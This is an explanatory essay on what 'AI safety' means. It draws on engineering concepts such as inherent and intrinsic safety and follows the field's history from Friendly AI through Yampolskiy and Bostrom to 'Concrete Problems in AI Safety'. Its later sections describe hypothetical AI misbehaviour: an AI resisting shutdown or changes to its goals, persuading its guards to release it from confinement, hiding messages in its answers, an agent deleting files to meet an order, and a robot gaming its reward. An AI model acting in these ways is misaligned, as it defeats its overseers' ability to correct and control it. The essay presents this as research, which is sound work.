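# The meaning of "AI safety" and the aim of building intrinsically safe systems

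## What safety means in engineering and what it can describe in AI

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Since the 2000s, people have used the term in several ways. Some writers mean the problem of giving a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, goals that keep it harmless. Others mean preventing accidents in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Governments have often used the term with national security in mind, and some researchers want it to cover every harm that AI causes. Some also hope for intrinsic safety, which comes from what a thing is or how its makers built it and does not rely on added safeguards such as filters, human checks or rules of use.

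Engineers worked out a vocabulary for all this long before AI needed one, on bridges, boilers and chemical plants.

### Freedom from unacceptable risk

In engineering, a thing is safe when it is free from unacceptable risk of harm. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) calls this a dominant definition, especially in industry, though not the only one. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A hazard is a state of a system that leads to harm in bad conditions. For example, a tank of hot flammable liquid is a hazard even though it hurts nobody until the liquid leaks and catches fire.

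No railway or hospital can run at zero risk, so safety depends on which risks count as "unacceptable", and no measurement can settle that. Fearnley and Habli describe acceptability as a value judgement that differs between industries. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) give the example of transport, where the public tolerates hundreds of thousands of road deaths a year but only tens of deaths in commercial aviation. In *Framing Risk* (2023), the US standards agency NIST declines to set an acceptable level of risk for AI, leaving it to law and industry norms and, where neither gives guidance, to each organisation. A company that profits from an AI system may therefore also decide how much risk other people bear.

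Safety engineering has traditionally counted harms to health, property and the environment, such as deaths, burns, wrecked equipment and pollution. Fearnley and Habli argue that the list has since grown much longer in AI. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) keeps to the traditional list. It states, in wording from an international standard, that AI systems should not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. NIST also distinguishes safety from reliability, the ability to perform as required without failure. A program can be reliable but unsafe if it supplies a working poison recipe on every request, and a program that crashes whenever somebody starts it is unreliable but harmless in most settings.

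A list of harms does not show which ones a designer is responsible for. Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) uses the example of a bridge. If it collapses, people blame the engineers. But people also dive from bridges, throw things at the ships below and jump to their deaths, and by custom engineers are not held responsible for most of this. Designers can often solve problems that later users cannot, which is a reason to extend their responsibility, but they cannot foresee every misuse. AI developers are in much the same position, because NIST observes that they often have no information about how customers may use a system.

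A further difficulty is that the probabilities may be wrong or missing. Hansson imagines a ship that analysts have shown to be almost unsinkable. Lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save, and the same money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may contain a mistake. The *Titanic* could float with four of its sixteen compartments flooded, and its owners provided lifeboats for only about half the people on board. The advice seems right for ships, but taken without limit it would justify any precaution at any price, and Hansson offers no rule for when to stop adding precautions.

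### Removing a hazard and guarding against it

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the safety literature and sorted them into four categories:

- *Inherently safe design* removes the hazard. An airship without hydrogen has no hydrogen to burn.
- *Safety reserves* leave room for error. Engineers who apply a safety factor of 2 design a bridge for twice the heaviest load they expect on it.
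- *Safe fail* means that a breakdown leaves the system in a harmless state. A dead man's handle stops the train when the driver falls asleep.
- *Procedural safeguards* are measures such as training, audits and posted warnings.

Removal usually comes first in the order of preference, and the fullest case for it comes from the chemical industry. Trevor Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, dates the systematic study of the idea to the 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, where leaking cyclohexane formed a vapour cloud that ignited. Plants of that kind held large stocks of hot liquid because each pass through the reactor converted only a little of it, so most of it was recirculated. According to AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, Kletz used a 1977 lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak" to ask plant designers whether they really needed such large quantities of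 flammable or toxic material, and whether something less dangerous would do.

Kletz's methods are to use less of a hazardous material, use it in a less hazardous form, replace it with a safer one, or eliminate the dangerous equipment or operation. For instance, water companies can control acidity with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. If an operator injects too much carbon dioxide, the excess doesn't dissolve, so it doesn't cause the problem that too much acid would.

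Kletz distinguished inherent safety from passive protection. Fire insulation is passive protection because nobody has to switch it on, but it can fall off or a maintenance crew can forget to put it back. Using a material that cannot burn is inherently safer. Kletz did not promise complete safety even then, because whatever replaces one hazard may bring another. For example, curing a coating with ultraviolet light avoids flammable solvents, but ultraviolet light is dangerous in the wrong place.

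Industry was slow to follow. Very few companies installed Higee, a compact rotating device that could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment and held a smaller amount of hazardous liquid. Managers distrusted the moving parts, and no project leader wanted to risk a delay for a small saving on the project's total cost.

### The same measures in machine learning

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, carried the four categories over to AI, and the paper with Alemzadeh developed them. Both begin with what ordinary training does. Given $m$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a correct answer $y_i$, training looks for the function $h$ with the smallest average error:

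$$R_m(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L(h(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $L$ measures how far a prediction lies from the right answer. Statisticians call this average the "empirical risk", which is confusing because it leaves out much of what engineers mean by risk. $L$ measures error but not any injury that results. The examples may also come from a different population than the one the model will meet, and they may not include unusual cases. If a hospital will use the model on only a handful of patients, a good average gives little assurance that the model will do well on them. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore define safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge.

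For inherently safe design, they propose using models simple enough for people to read and excluding any input that does not cause the outcome. Their example is an IBM project to predict which employees would resign within six months. The team insisted on readable rules, and by reading them found that some predictions relied on contracts that bound staff to stay for a fixed period after IBM had bought their company. This pattern was real in the old data but would not hold in future, so a model that relied on it would have made wrong predictions without warning.

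In machine learning, designers can build in a safety reserve by planning for bad conditions. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever they do not know about the conditions of use, and $R^*(\theta)$ for the lowest risk they could have reached had they known it. They choose the model $h$ that minimizes the worst shortfall, $\max_\theta\,(R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta))$. This model may do slightly worse on average, but there is a limit on how badly it can do.

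To fail safely, a model can decline to answer and pass the case to a person. It usually does this when a case is close to the boundary between two answers, where examples of both kinds overlap. This works for familiar cases, but an unusual case can lie far from the boundary in a region with no training examples, where the model's apparent confidence means very little. For example, one employee in the IBM data, in Australia, had gone 17 years without a promotion and resembled nobody else. Varshney and Alemzadeh always send such cases to a human. A car at speed leaves no time for that, so it can only stop or fall back on a simpler system. Varshney and Alemzadeh's procedural safeguards include interfaces that warn inexperienced users, and open code and data that outsiders can audit.

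Inherent safety is the engineering category that is hardest to apply to AI. An airship without hydrogen can't have a hydrogen fire, whoever is on duty, but a readable model removes no hazard until someone reads it, notices the odd rule and takes it out, so it seems more like an aid to inspection. In 2016 Varshney and Alemzadeh knew of no self-driving car with an inherently safe design. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the same four categories, described inherently safe AI as still far off, and focused on safe failure and safety margins.

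### Intrinsically safe equipment and its surroundings

Electrical engineers have used the term "intrinsically safe" in a precise sense for decades. Kletz at first used it for chemical plants, but switched to "inherently" because it was already taken. A spark from a radio or a sensor can set off an explosion in a refinery or a mine. Intrinsically safe equipment prevents this by carrying so little energy in its circuits that no spark or hot surface in them could ignite the gas. Resistors limit the current, diodes limit the voltage, and designers avoid large components that store charge. Motors and most lighting need too much power to qualify. Another remedy is a flameproof box, which is strong enough to contain an explosion inside it. In intrinsically safe equipment, the energy must stay low even when something breaks. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *§2540.2. General* lists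 damaged wiring, failed components, excess voltage and maintenance work among the conditions that the equipment must withstand.

Intrinsic safety is about as close as engineering comes to making safety a property of the object itself, but its definitions still refer to the surrounding air. The US mining rule *30 CFR § 75.301*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, describes equipment that cannot ignite a mixture of air with methane or natural gas. California's definition refers to "a specific hazardous atmospheric mixture".

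Whether a device is safe depends on the gas around it. The trade association AEMT (2018) lists propane in gas group IIA and hydrogen in group IIC. A supplier's handbook, Heating and Process' *Hazardous Area Zones, Definitions & Explosion Protection Technical Guide*, puts the ignition energy at 260 microjoules for group IIA and 18 for group IIC. A device that could release 100 microjoules in its worst fault would be safe in propane, but in hydrogen it could release more than five times the energy needed for an explosion.

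The equipment required also depends on where it will be used. *Hazardous Area Classification and Control of Ignition Sources*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, distinguishes three zones. Explosive gas is present continuously or for long periods in zone 0, likely during normal operation in zone 1, and unlikely and brief in zone 2. Intrinsically safe equipment of grade "ia" may be used in zone 0, while grade "ib" is for zone 1. HSE regards the whole method as unsuitable beside a furnace with open flames, since the flames will ignite leaking fuel however good the wiring is. Safety there depends on sound pipes and on how quickly operators can detect and shut off a leak.

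"Intrinsically safe" therefore means unable to ignite a specific gas in a specific zone despite specific faults. Engineers can leave out these details because they know the gases and have measured them. Anyone who calls an AI intrinsically safe has to say what corresponds to the gas, which is much harder for a system that millions of strangers use for their own purposes.

### One error rate, two uses

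Suppose that a model errs once in 1,000 uses. If a streaming service takes a million film suggestions from it, about 1,000 viewers get a film they dislike. Now suppose that hospitals take a million drug doses from a model with the same error rate, and that a pharmacist checks every dose. If the pharmacists catch 90% of the errors (an assumption, to keep the arithmetic simple), the number of wrong doses that reach patients is

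$$1{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times(1-0.9)=100.$$

Varshney would put the doses among "Type A" applications, where errors can seriously harm people, and the films among "Type B", where they cannot. The figure of one in 1,000 also deserves less trust for the doses. A streaming service can check it against millions of clicks, but a hospital sees fewer cases, and its patients may not resemble those in the training data.

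Safety depends on the pharmacists as much as on the model. If they come to trust the software and catch only half of its errors, 500 wrong doses get through, even though the model hasn't changed. People do adjust in this way, and Hansson cites evidence that drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later.

Whether 100 wrong doses in a million is acceptable depends on the standard of safety. In *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond list several possible standards. A safe AI system might be one that does no harm, one that does more good than harm, or one that does less harm than whatever it replaces. If doctors and pharmacists without the software had let through 300 wrong doses in a million, using the software would fail the first standard but meet the last.

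The film suggestions are also less simple than they look. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count unwanted events of low severity as safety issues. Einarsson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of researchers, engineers and lawyers, hold that scale matters as much as the harm to each person, so a feed that slightly worsens one user's body image becomes a serious matter when it reaches millions every day. Annoyance probably never adds up to an injury, however many people feel it. The disagreement is over small harms that build up in the same person or spread through a population, which a threshold applied to one event at a time will miss.

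In the hospital example, the word "safe" could describe any of four things. The first is the model, meaning the trained network alone, and the rate of one error in 1,000 describes only this. The second is the AI system, which is the model together with the software, tools and filters through which it acts, such as a program that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum. The third is the deployment context, meaning the people, tasks, rules and organisations around the system, including the pharmacists and the time they have for each check. The fourth is society, which matters when most of a country's hospitals depend on the same model and share its mistakes. A developer can test the model, and usually the AI system, before release, but generally can't see the pharmacists' workload.

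Arguments about AI safety also often refer to alignment and existential risk. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values that some person or group intends. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Its severity is the highest possible, and its likelihood is hard to estimate because there is no accident record to use.

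## Friendly AI and the first calls for AI safety engineering, up to 2014

Early definitions of a safe AI program dealt more with everyday harms, such as lost files, than with existential risk. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) started from the First Law in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which forbids robots to injure people or, by doing nothing, to let them come to harm. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells a software agent, a program that plans and acts by itself, to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents. In another, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. Both machines follow their orders. Weld and Etzioni expected society to reject such machines unless someone found a credible way to make them safe.

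### Safe agents and medical software

Weld and Etzioni called an agent safe when it guarantees never to violate certain conditions, even if it has to refuse an order. One such condition is that every document either still exists or has a copy on tape. Let $C$ be a condition of this kind, $W_0$ the state of the world before the agent acts, and $W_j$ the state after its $j$th action. A plan of $n$ actions satisfies the condition if, for each document (or whatever else $C$ is about),

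$$C \text{ true in } W_0 \;\Rightarrow\; C \text{ true in } W_j \text{ for all } j=1,\dots,n.$$

The agent doesn't have to repair damage that existed before it started. Before adding an action to its plan, it checks whether the action would violate a condition. If so, it looks for a way to prevent the violation, such as copying the document to tape, and drops the action if it finds none.

The definition is precise, but it covers only the harms that somebody has thought to write down. The method also assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about its surroundings and that only the agent changes them. Weld and Etzioni were wary of the half of Asimov's law that concerns inaction, because an agent that tried to stop people from harming themselves would probably annoy them and might be too busy looking for dangers to do useful work. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about AI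 risk includes a more extreme case from fiction, Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*. Its machines, which have orders to "guard men from harm", interfere in every part of life and lobotomize people who resist.

Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory took up the problem for agents that learn, since learning can undo whatever a programmer has checked beforehand. In Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, which builds on an idea Gordon published in 1998, agents follow plans with a finite number of states, so a program can search every state an agent can reach and either confirm a property such as "Never delete a user's file" or return a counterexample. The agent rechecks its plan each time it learns something. Gordon proved that some kinds of learning always preserve certain properties, so the agent can skip the check in those cases. For other kinds, Gordon found shortcuts,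 one of them up to half a billion times faster than checking from scratch.

The cognitive scientist John Fox became interested in safety through medicine. His 2000 book with Subrata Das, *Safe and Sound*, is about AI in hazardous applications, where small faults can "spell human catastrophe", as Fox put it in an overview. In April 2001 he wrote to other researchers about the book under the heading "Safety in AI decision making and planning systems". Like Weld and Etzioni, Fox took safety to mean keeping a program of limited ability from doing damage in a particular job.

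### Friendly AI

Less than two months later, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky sought to make a much more powerful kind of machine safe. He had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence the year before to build safe advanced AI, as Burden recounts in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023). "Friendly AI" meant AI that benefits people and does not harm them, once it can make plans in the real world in pursuit of goals. The definition also had to hold for systems far beyond human ability, so Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since it would fail in the long run.

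Yudkowsky explained this extreme case with the example of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will pay the toll, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will come, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. He argued that designers of Friendly AI should be cautious like the engineer and plan for an AI that improves itself to superintelligence within weeks or hours, has its own advanced nanotechnology, and leaves no room for irreversible mistakes.

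Yudkowsky thought that scenarios deserve attention according to their stakes as well as their probability. With six billion people alive, a 0.1% chance that everyone dies amounts to $0.001\times 6$ billion $=6$ million expected deaths, about as bad as the certain deaths of all the drivers and pedestrians who depend on one city's traffic-control AI. He did not want to decide by such arithmetic alone, however.

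Yudkowsky also argued that an AI that stays Friendly when it has nanotechnology will probably stay Friendly when it controls traffic, just as a bridge designed for tanks can carry a minivan. This seems right about the AI's intentions but less so about its skill, since a well-meaning AI can still misjudge how long a truck takes to brake on ice.

Yudkowsky thought a list of prohibitions was not enough, because he expected the programmers to get some of their moral instructions wrong. He therefore argued that the AI should be designed to want to learn what Friendliness requires and to correct its makers' errors. He had little hope for safeguards against an AI that lacked this motive: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He still supported safeguards, because a hardware fault might corrupt a good system, and he thought a Friendly AI should agree to help build them.

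Yudkowsky's working definition of friendliness rested on people's own choices. A friendly AI should not cause pain, death or alteration that a person does not want, and should try to fulfil people's requests. A later proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, would have the AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agree. Burden points out that the proposal does not specify how much agreement is needed.

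### The origin of the phrase "AI safety"

Yudkowsky called the goal "Friendly AI". The University of Louisville credits one of its own computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, with the phrase "AI safety". Its *Q&A* (2024) dates the coinage to a 2011 publication, and its *Heading off catastrophe* (2025) says he "literally coined" the phrase.

Both the phrase "AI safety" and the idea of placing safety in an AI's values were in circulation eight years before Yampolskiy's paper. On 11 May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a researcher in Madison, Wisconsin, used the phrase three times in an email to two mailing lists during an argument with Yudkowsky. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, wrote that "the proper domain for ensuring AI safety is the AI's values", rather than its reasoning process.

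Hibbard may not have been the first to use the phrase either. The email doesn't define it, which suggests that its readers needed no definition. Similar expressions appeared earlier. Weld and Etzioni wrote of "agent safety" in 1994, and Fox's 2001 heading comes close. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, applied the phrase to Fox's medical work in an interview, *John Fox on AI safety*. The interview is evidence of how MIRI used the phrase, but it doesn't establish that Fox used it in 2000.

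Yampolskiy has a better claim to "AI safety engineering", which he proposed as the name of a field in a conference paper of October 2011. He and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, expanded the paper into *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which presents the name as new but cites Gordon's work as an early part of the field. "AI safety" became common among machine learning researchers only after 2015, with papers such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

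### Yampolskiy's case against machine ethics

Yampolskiy's *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* attacked machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that make moral decisions. In the expanded version, Yampolskiy and Fox object that most work in the field debates which school of human ethics to program, such as Kant's or the utilitarians'. People disagree about ethics, they argue, so no single code would satisfy humanity as a whole. Researchers had also proposed a moral version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to answer moral questions as people do. Yampolskiy and Fox reply that passing would show only that the machine can predict people's answers. The machine might have no motive to act on them, and the people it imitates often act badly by their own standards.

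In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, Yampolskiy gave as a further reason that people who hand life-and-death judgements to machines may be unable to take that power back and have no way to punish a machine that judges wrongly. Yampolskiy preferred to treat AI as a product, which either meets its formal specification or doesn't. For example, a military drone might find possible targets by itself but leave the decision to fire to a person. For similar reasons, Yampolskiy opposed rights for machines. Yampolskiy and Fox argued that designers should leave out features, such as the capacity to suffer, that would give a machine a claim to rights.

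The 2011 paper ends its argument by challenging other scientists to build systems that can prove they are safe "even under recursive self-improvement", in which an AI designs a better version of itself, which then designs a better one, and so on. Later proposals for mathematical guarantees, such as Guaranteed Safe AI, again demanded proof.

Yampolskiy and Fox want a safety mechanism to survive thousands of such generations without human help, and simple arithmetic shows why testing would not satisfy them. Suppose that each new version has a 99.9% chance of keeping its predecessor's safety, and that these chances are independent. After 1,000 generations the chance that safety has survived is

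$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

The expanded paper also changes what must be proved. Yampolskiy's original challenge was to prove that a system is safe, which for a simple product could mean that it never does certain things. Yampolskiy and Fox want systems with human-friendly values that they "provably retain". They reject rules on behaviour because a superintelligent system could probably get round them, and write that the AI "must want to cooperate". But proving that an AI will keep its values doesn't show that the values are good, since an AI could also provably keep a bad goal for ever. Hibbard, for instance, wanted to give AIs simple measures of human happiness at first and let learning refine them. Yampolskiy and Fox warn that an AI that maximized happiness alone might wire people's brains to an electrical supply.

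The methods of the time were far from producing such proofs. Gordon could check an agent's plan because the plan had finitely many states and "never delete a user's file" is a definite property, but nobody had written down human-friendly values in a form that a program could check.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, adds another difficulty. Here $\Box P$ means "the system can prove $P$". By the theorem, a system that can prove $\Box P\rightarrow P$, meaning that $P$ is true if the system can prove it, can already prove $P$. This matters if an AI will switch on a successor only after proving that everything the successor can prove is true. If both reason from the same axioms, the AI has to prove $\Box P\rightarrow P$ for every statement, including false ones such as $0=1$. By Löb's theorem it could then prove that $0=1$, so its reasoning would be worthless. It could still approve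 a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. Yampolskiy and Fox accept that the theorem may make such self-proof impossible, and that no existing theory could be used to prove that an AI's goals would survive.

### From superintelligence to safe goals

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the possible remedies into capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. Sealed computers and the threat of shutdown belong to capability control, and Friendly AI to motivation selection. Bostrom thought that capability control could help for a while, but that lasting safety would have to come from the AI's goals. This is a claim about intrinsic safety, and in the writings of Yudkowsky, Bostrom, and Yampolskiy and Fox it rests on four premises:

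- AI will become far more capable than the people who oversee it.
- Unless its designers take special care, its goals will conflict with human survival.
- No external limit will hold it.
- Designers can give it good goals that it will keep.

The belief in vastly superior machines goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that a machine better at it than any human could design a still better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The astronomer Martin Rees placed some believers in such an explosion at or beyond the "visionary fringe". Burden considers that scepticism reasonable for its time, because neither a formal theory nor observations supported the early arguments.

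Two ideas explain why AI was expected to conflict with human survival. The first is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a more intelligent AI would not automatically be kinder. The second is Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives an AI reason to preserve itself, acquire resources and resist changes to the goal. In Bostrom's example, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops anyone who tries to interfere. Changing the order to exactly one million paperclips doesn't remove the danger, because the AI can always become slightly more certain of the total by counting again, and might turn the planet into a counting machine to do so.

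Burden questions whether a superintelligence would behave like this. The example assumes an AI that always chooses whatever scores best against a fixed measure, but humans do not obviously behave that way, and they are the most generally intelligent species known. Yampolskiy and Fox note that goals favouring human welfare make up a tiny part of all possible goals, but designers do not pick goals at random. The premise needs evidence that designers who try to choose good goals will usually fail. The paperclip story illustrates such a failure without establishing how common it would be.

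Yampolskiy and Fox give the fullest case against external limits. They argue that any set of rules will have loopholes, and that an AI in a sealed computer could persuade its guards to let it out. Rewards and punishments would fail too, because a system much stronger than the state has no reason to fear the police and needs nothing that people could offer in trade. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed, arguing that people should care less about what robots want than about whether they obey the law. If robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves, they would also have reason to respect human property. Yampolskiy and Fox answer that this might work for machines of roughly human ability but not for a single mind stronger than everyone else together. Their reply depends on there being only one such mind, whereas Hanson was writing about a society of robots.

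The case against limits also depends a good deal on how superintelligence is defined. Burden remarks that if a superintelligence can by definition outsmart humanity at every turn, it is hard to see how people could ever win. Yampolskiy and Fox themselves thought limits useful against weaker systems, though they called such confinement a stopgap. They describe a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test. The scientist asks a confined AI only which to try first. The answer takes one bit for each cure, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and since a human devised both cures, neither can be a trick by the AI. If one of them works, bad advice delays the cure by three years.

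Despite his paper with Fox, Yampolskiy doubts that designers can supply good goals. In the MIRI interview he calls every step towards Friendly AI impossible, because human values are inconsistent and keep changing, and because nobody could verify that an AI more intelligent than its makers would go on following them. An AI might also stop being kind to humans, as some people who grow up wanting to serve God later abandon that goal.

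Muehlhauser, a former Christian, had done that but did not think the comparison settled the matter. People are not built around a fixed set of goals, and an AI that was built around one would judge any change by the goals it already had. Yampolskiy and Fox make the same point with an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky: Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. Muehlhauser conceded that even such an AI might change its final goals in some cases, and hoped that researchers could identify and prevent those cases.

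If an AI protects its goals in this way, it will protect bad ones too, and its makers may need to switch it off. Burden reports an analysis by Nate Soares and colleagues of an AI with a shutdown button. An AI that places too little value on being shut down will resist, and one that places too much value on it will try to get people to press the button. An AI that is indifferent has reason to take large risks and force a shutdown if they fail.

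Even if AI would surpass its overseers, have dangerous goals and escape every limit, it wouldn't follow that designers can make it safe. They could also decline to build it. Yampolskiy thought that fully autonomous machines could never be safe and that nobody should build them, but he doubted that the world would listen. Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI might be impossible. He asked the engineer's question of whether the risk, in this case of human extinction, could become low enough to accept, especially if less careful developers were about to switch on their own systems.

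The comparison with chemical plants also makes it less clear what "intrinsic" means for AI. The nearest equivalent in AI to Kletz's smaller stocks of dangerous material would be a less capable system. Friendly AI keeps all the capability and relies on the AI never wanting to misuse it. It also has no counterpart to the named gas, because Yudkowsky's ideal AI had to be friendly in any job, from directing traffic to running a solar system.

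### Companies, laws and ordinary accidents

Two days before the email about AI safety, Hibbard (2003) objected in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that Yudkowsky had left out politics. He argued that even if researchers wanted an AI to serve everyone, the corporations and governments that own the largest computers would decide its values. Hibbard expected them to choose profit or military and political power, and thought the only remedy was a public movement that forced governments to regulate AI.

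Yudkowsky had rejected regulation, partly because legislators would probably demand unbreakable rules like Asimov's, which he thought unworkable. He also argued that a court could not check whether programmers had really understood Friendliness, just as a law could not make bad programmers write well-organized code. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, and he trusted them more than a committee. Hibbard answered that history "vividly teaches the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals". Yudkowsky's point about courts is serious, but it also weakens the case for trusting researchers, because if no outsider can tell whether an AI is Friendly, the public cannot tell whether the researchers have succeeded.

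Yampolskiy and Fox proposed review boards, like those in medicine, to examine AI research and restrict any that might lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI of roughly human ability or above. Restrictions could range from supervision to a ban. They called research on narrow AI, such as mail sorting or spellchecking, "certainly ethical". Because the boards would look for a route to general intelligence, they might approve a program that recommends drug doses without checking how often it gets the dose wrong.

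People who built medical software had to ask that question. Fox and Thomson, in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, list four ways to make such programs safe: engineering the software rigorously, controlling the quality of the medical content, actively managing hazards while the system is in use, and documenting the system so that users and others can review it. They also found that the law on liability was unclear and that many suppliers seemed to rely on disclaimers. All of this matters even for a program with no goals of its own, and much of the work falls to the people who run and use it.

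Gordon's example of an ordinary accident was a 1991 power failure that involved no AI. In Gordon's account, New York's electric utilities could not meet demand, and the telephone company AT&T tried to help by connecting its own generators to the local grid. The grid overloaded and AT&T lost power. Its regional network failed, and the failure spread to communications across the country and shut down air traffic control. Gordon expected software agents to take over such decisions. An agent with entirely friendly goals could have made the same decision as AT&T and grounded the planes.

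## "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the turn to accidents in machine learning

In January 2015 Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hibbard, Yampolskiy, Weld and Etzioni all signed the same open letter, although they had very different ideas of a safe machine. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with existential risks. Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Geoffrey Hinton of Google also signed it, and it eventually collected more than 11,000 signatures. According to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, the institute had brought dozens of the signatories together in Puerto Rico at the start of the month.

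The letter asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The word "safety" does not occur in it.

### The research priorities of 2015

A longer document with the same title, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), listed the research that the signatories had in mind. It starts with economic questions: which jobs machines will take over and when, what will happen to wages, and whether GDP will still be a useful measure of how well people are doing. It then turns to law and ethics. Russell and colleagues note that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 road deaths in the US each year, the manufacturers might face 20,000 lawsuits rather than receive thanks for the lives saved. They also ask whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, and what will happen to privacy when machines can interpret phone calls and camera footage.

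Only then do they turn to computer science, which they divide into four areas:

- *Verification* asks whether the builders built the system right, meaning that it provably meets its specification.
- *Validity* asks whether they built the right system.
- *Security* is about keeping outsiders from manipulating it.
- *Control* asks whether people can still correct a badly built system once it is running.

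A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then the behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$". The system can still do harm if $\phi$ is false in the real world, or if $\psi$ isn't what people wanted. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the floor holds 100 grams of dirt, a robot that keeps dumping its container and cleaning up again can collect 1,000 grams in ten rounds, but the floor is no cleaner than it was after the first. A correct proof that this robot maximizes the dirt it collects would not show that it does what people wanted.

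The long-term part of the agenda covers the same four areas for AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. It includes sealed "containers" for dangerous systems and designs that do not resist shutdown. Russell and colleagues compared this research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably not burn down. They didn't claim that AI this capable was likely.

On this agenda AI can do harm while working perfectly, for example by putting people out of work.

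### What counts as an accident

In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which addressed a much smaller part of the agenda, mostly concerning validity. The paper defined an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that emerges from the poor design of a machine learning system. In an accident, the designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system does something harmful and unexpected instead.

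Whether a harm counts as an accident depends on what the designer intended, not on its kind or severity, so a broken vase and an overloaded power grid both qualify. When a burglar's robot picks locks as planned, that is not an accident, and neither is discrimination by a hiring program when the employer wanted it. Amodei and colleagues list privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related topics. They strongly support work on these topics but leave it to others. Setting policy aside also excludes the economic questions that came first in the 2015 agenda. The paper describes how a robot might go wrong but sets no level of acceptable risk, so an engineer could not use it to decide when a robot is safe enough to sell.

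"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicts that accidents will matter more as AI systems become more autonomous and work in more complicated surroundings. It also points to the growing use of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. Most of the paper's examples involve an imaginary office-cleaning robot trained this way.

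### The vase

The robot's first problem is side effects. It may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to get its work done and its reward does not depend on the vase.

Suppose that a fast route earns the robot 10 points and breaks a vase, while a slow route earns 8 and breaks nothing. The designer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of impact on the surroundings, and the broken vase counts as one unit. The robot compares

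$$\text{fast: } 10-\lambda\times 1 \qquad\qquad \text{slow: } 8-\lambda\times 0$$

and takes the slow route if $\lambda$ is greater than 2. But this works only if the designer's measure of impact includes the vase. If it doesn't, both routes have an impact of zero, and the robot takes the fast one even with a penalty of 1,000.

The designer could penalize the robot specifically for breaking vases, but it might then short out an electrical socket or damage a wall. Weld and Etzioni's safe agent had the same weakness, since it respected only the conditions someone had written down. Amodei and colleagues therefore look for a general measure of impact that doesn't require a list of specific harms.

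A general measure of impact also counts harmless changes. Suppose the slow route scuffs the carpet, for an impact of 0.5. The robot now takes the slow route only if $8-0.5\lambda>10-\lambda$, so $\lambda$ must exceed 4. If $\lambda$ exceeds 16, the slow route scores less than zero, and the robot does best by never moving.

It is also unclear what to measure impact against. If the robot compares the office with how it looked at the start, it will resist changes that people make, for instance by putting back a chair that someone has moved. It could instead compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but standing still can cause harm if the robot is carrying a heavy box. The measured impact also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan can be described as constant or as always changing.

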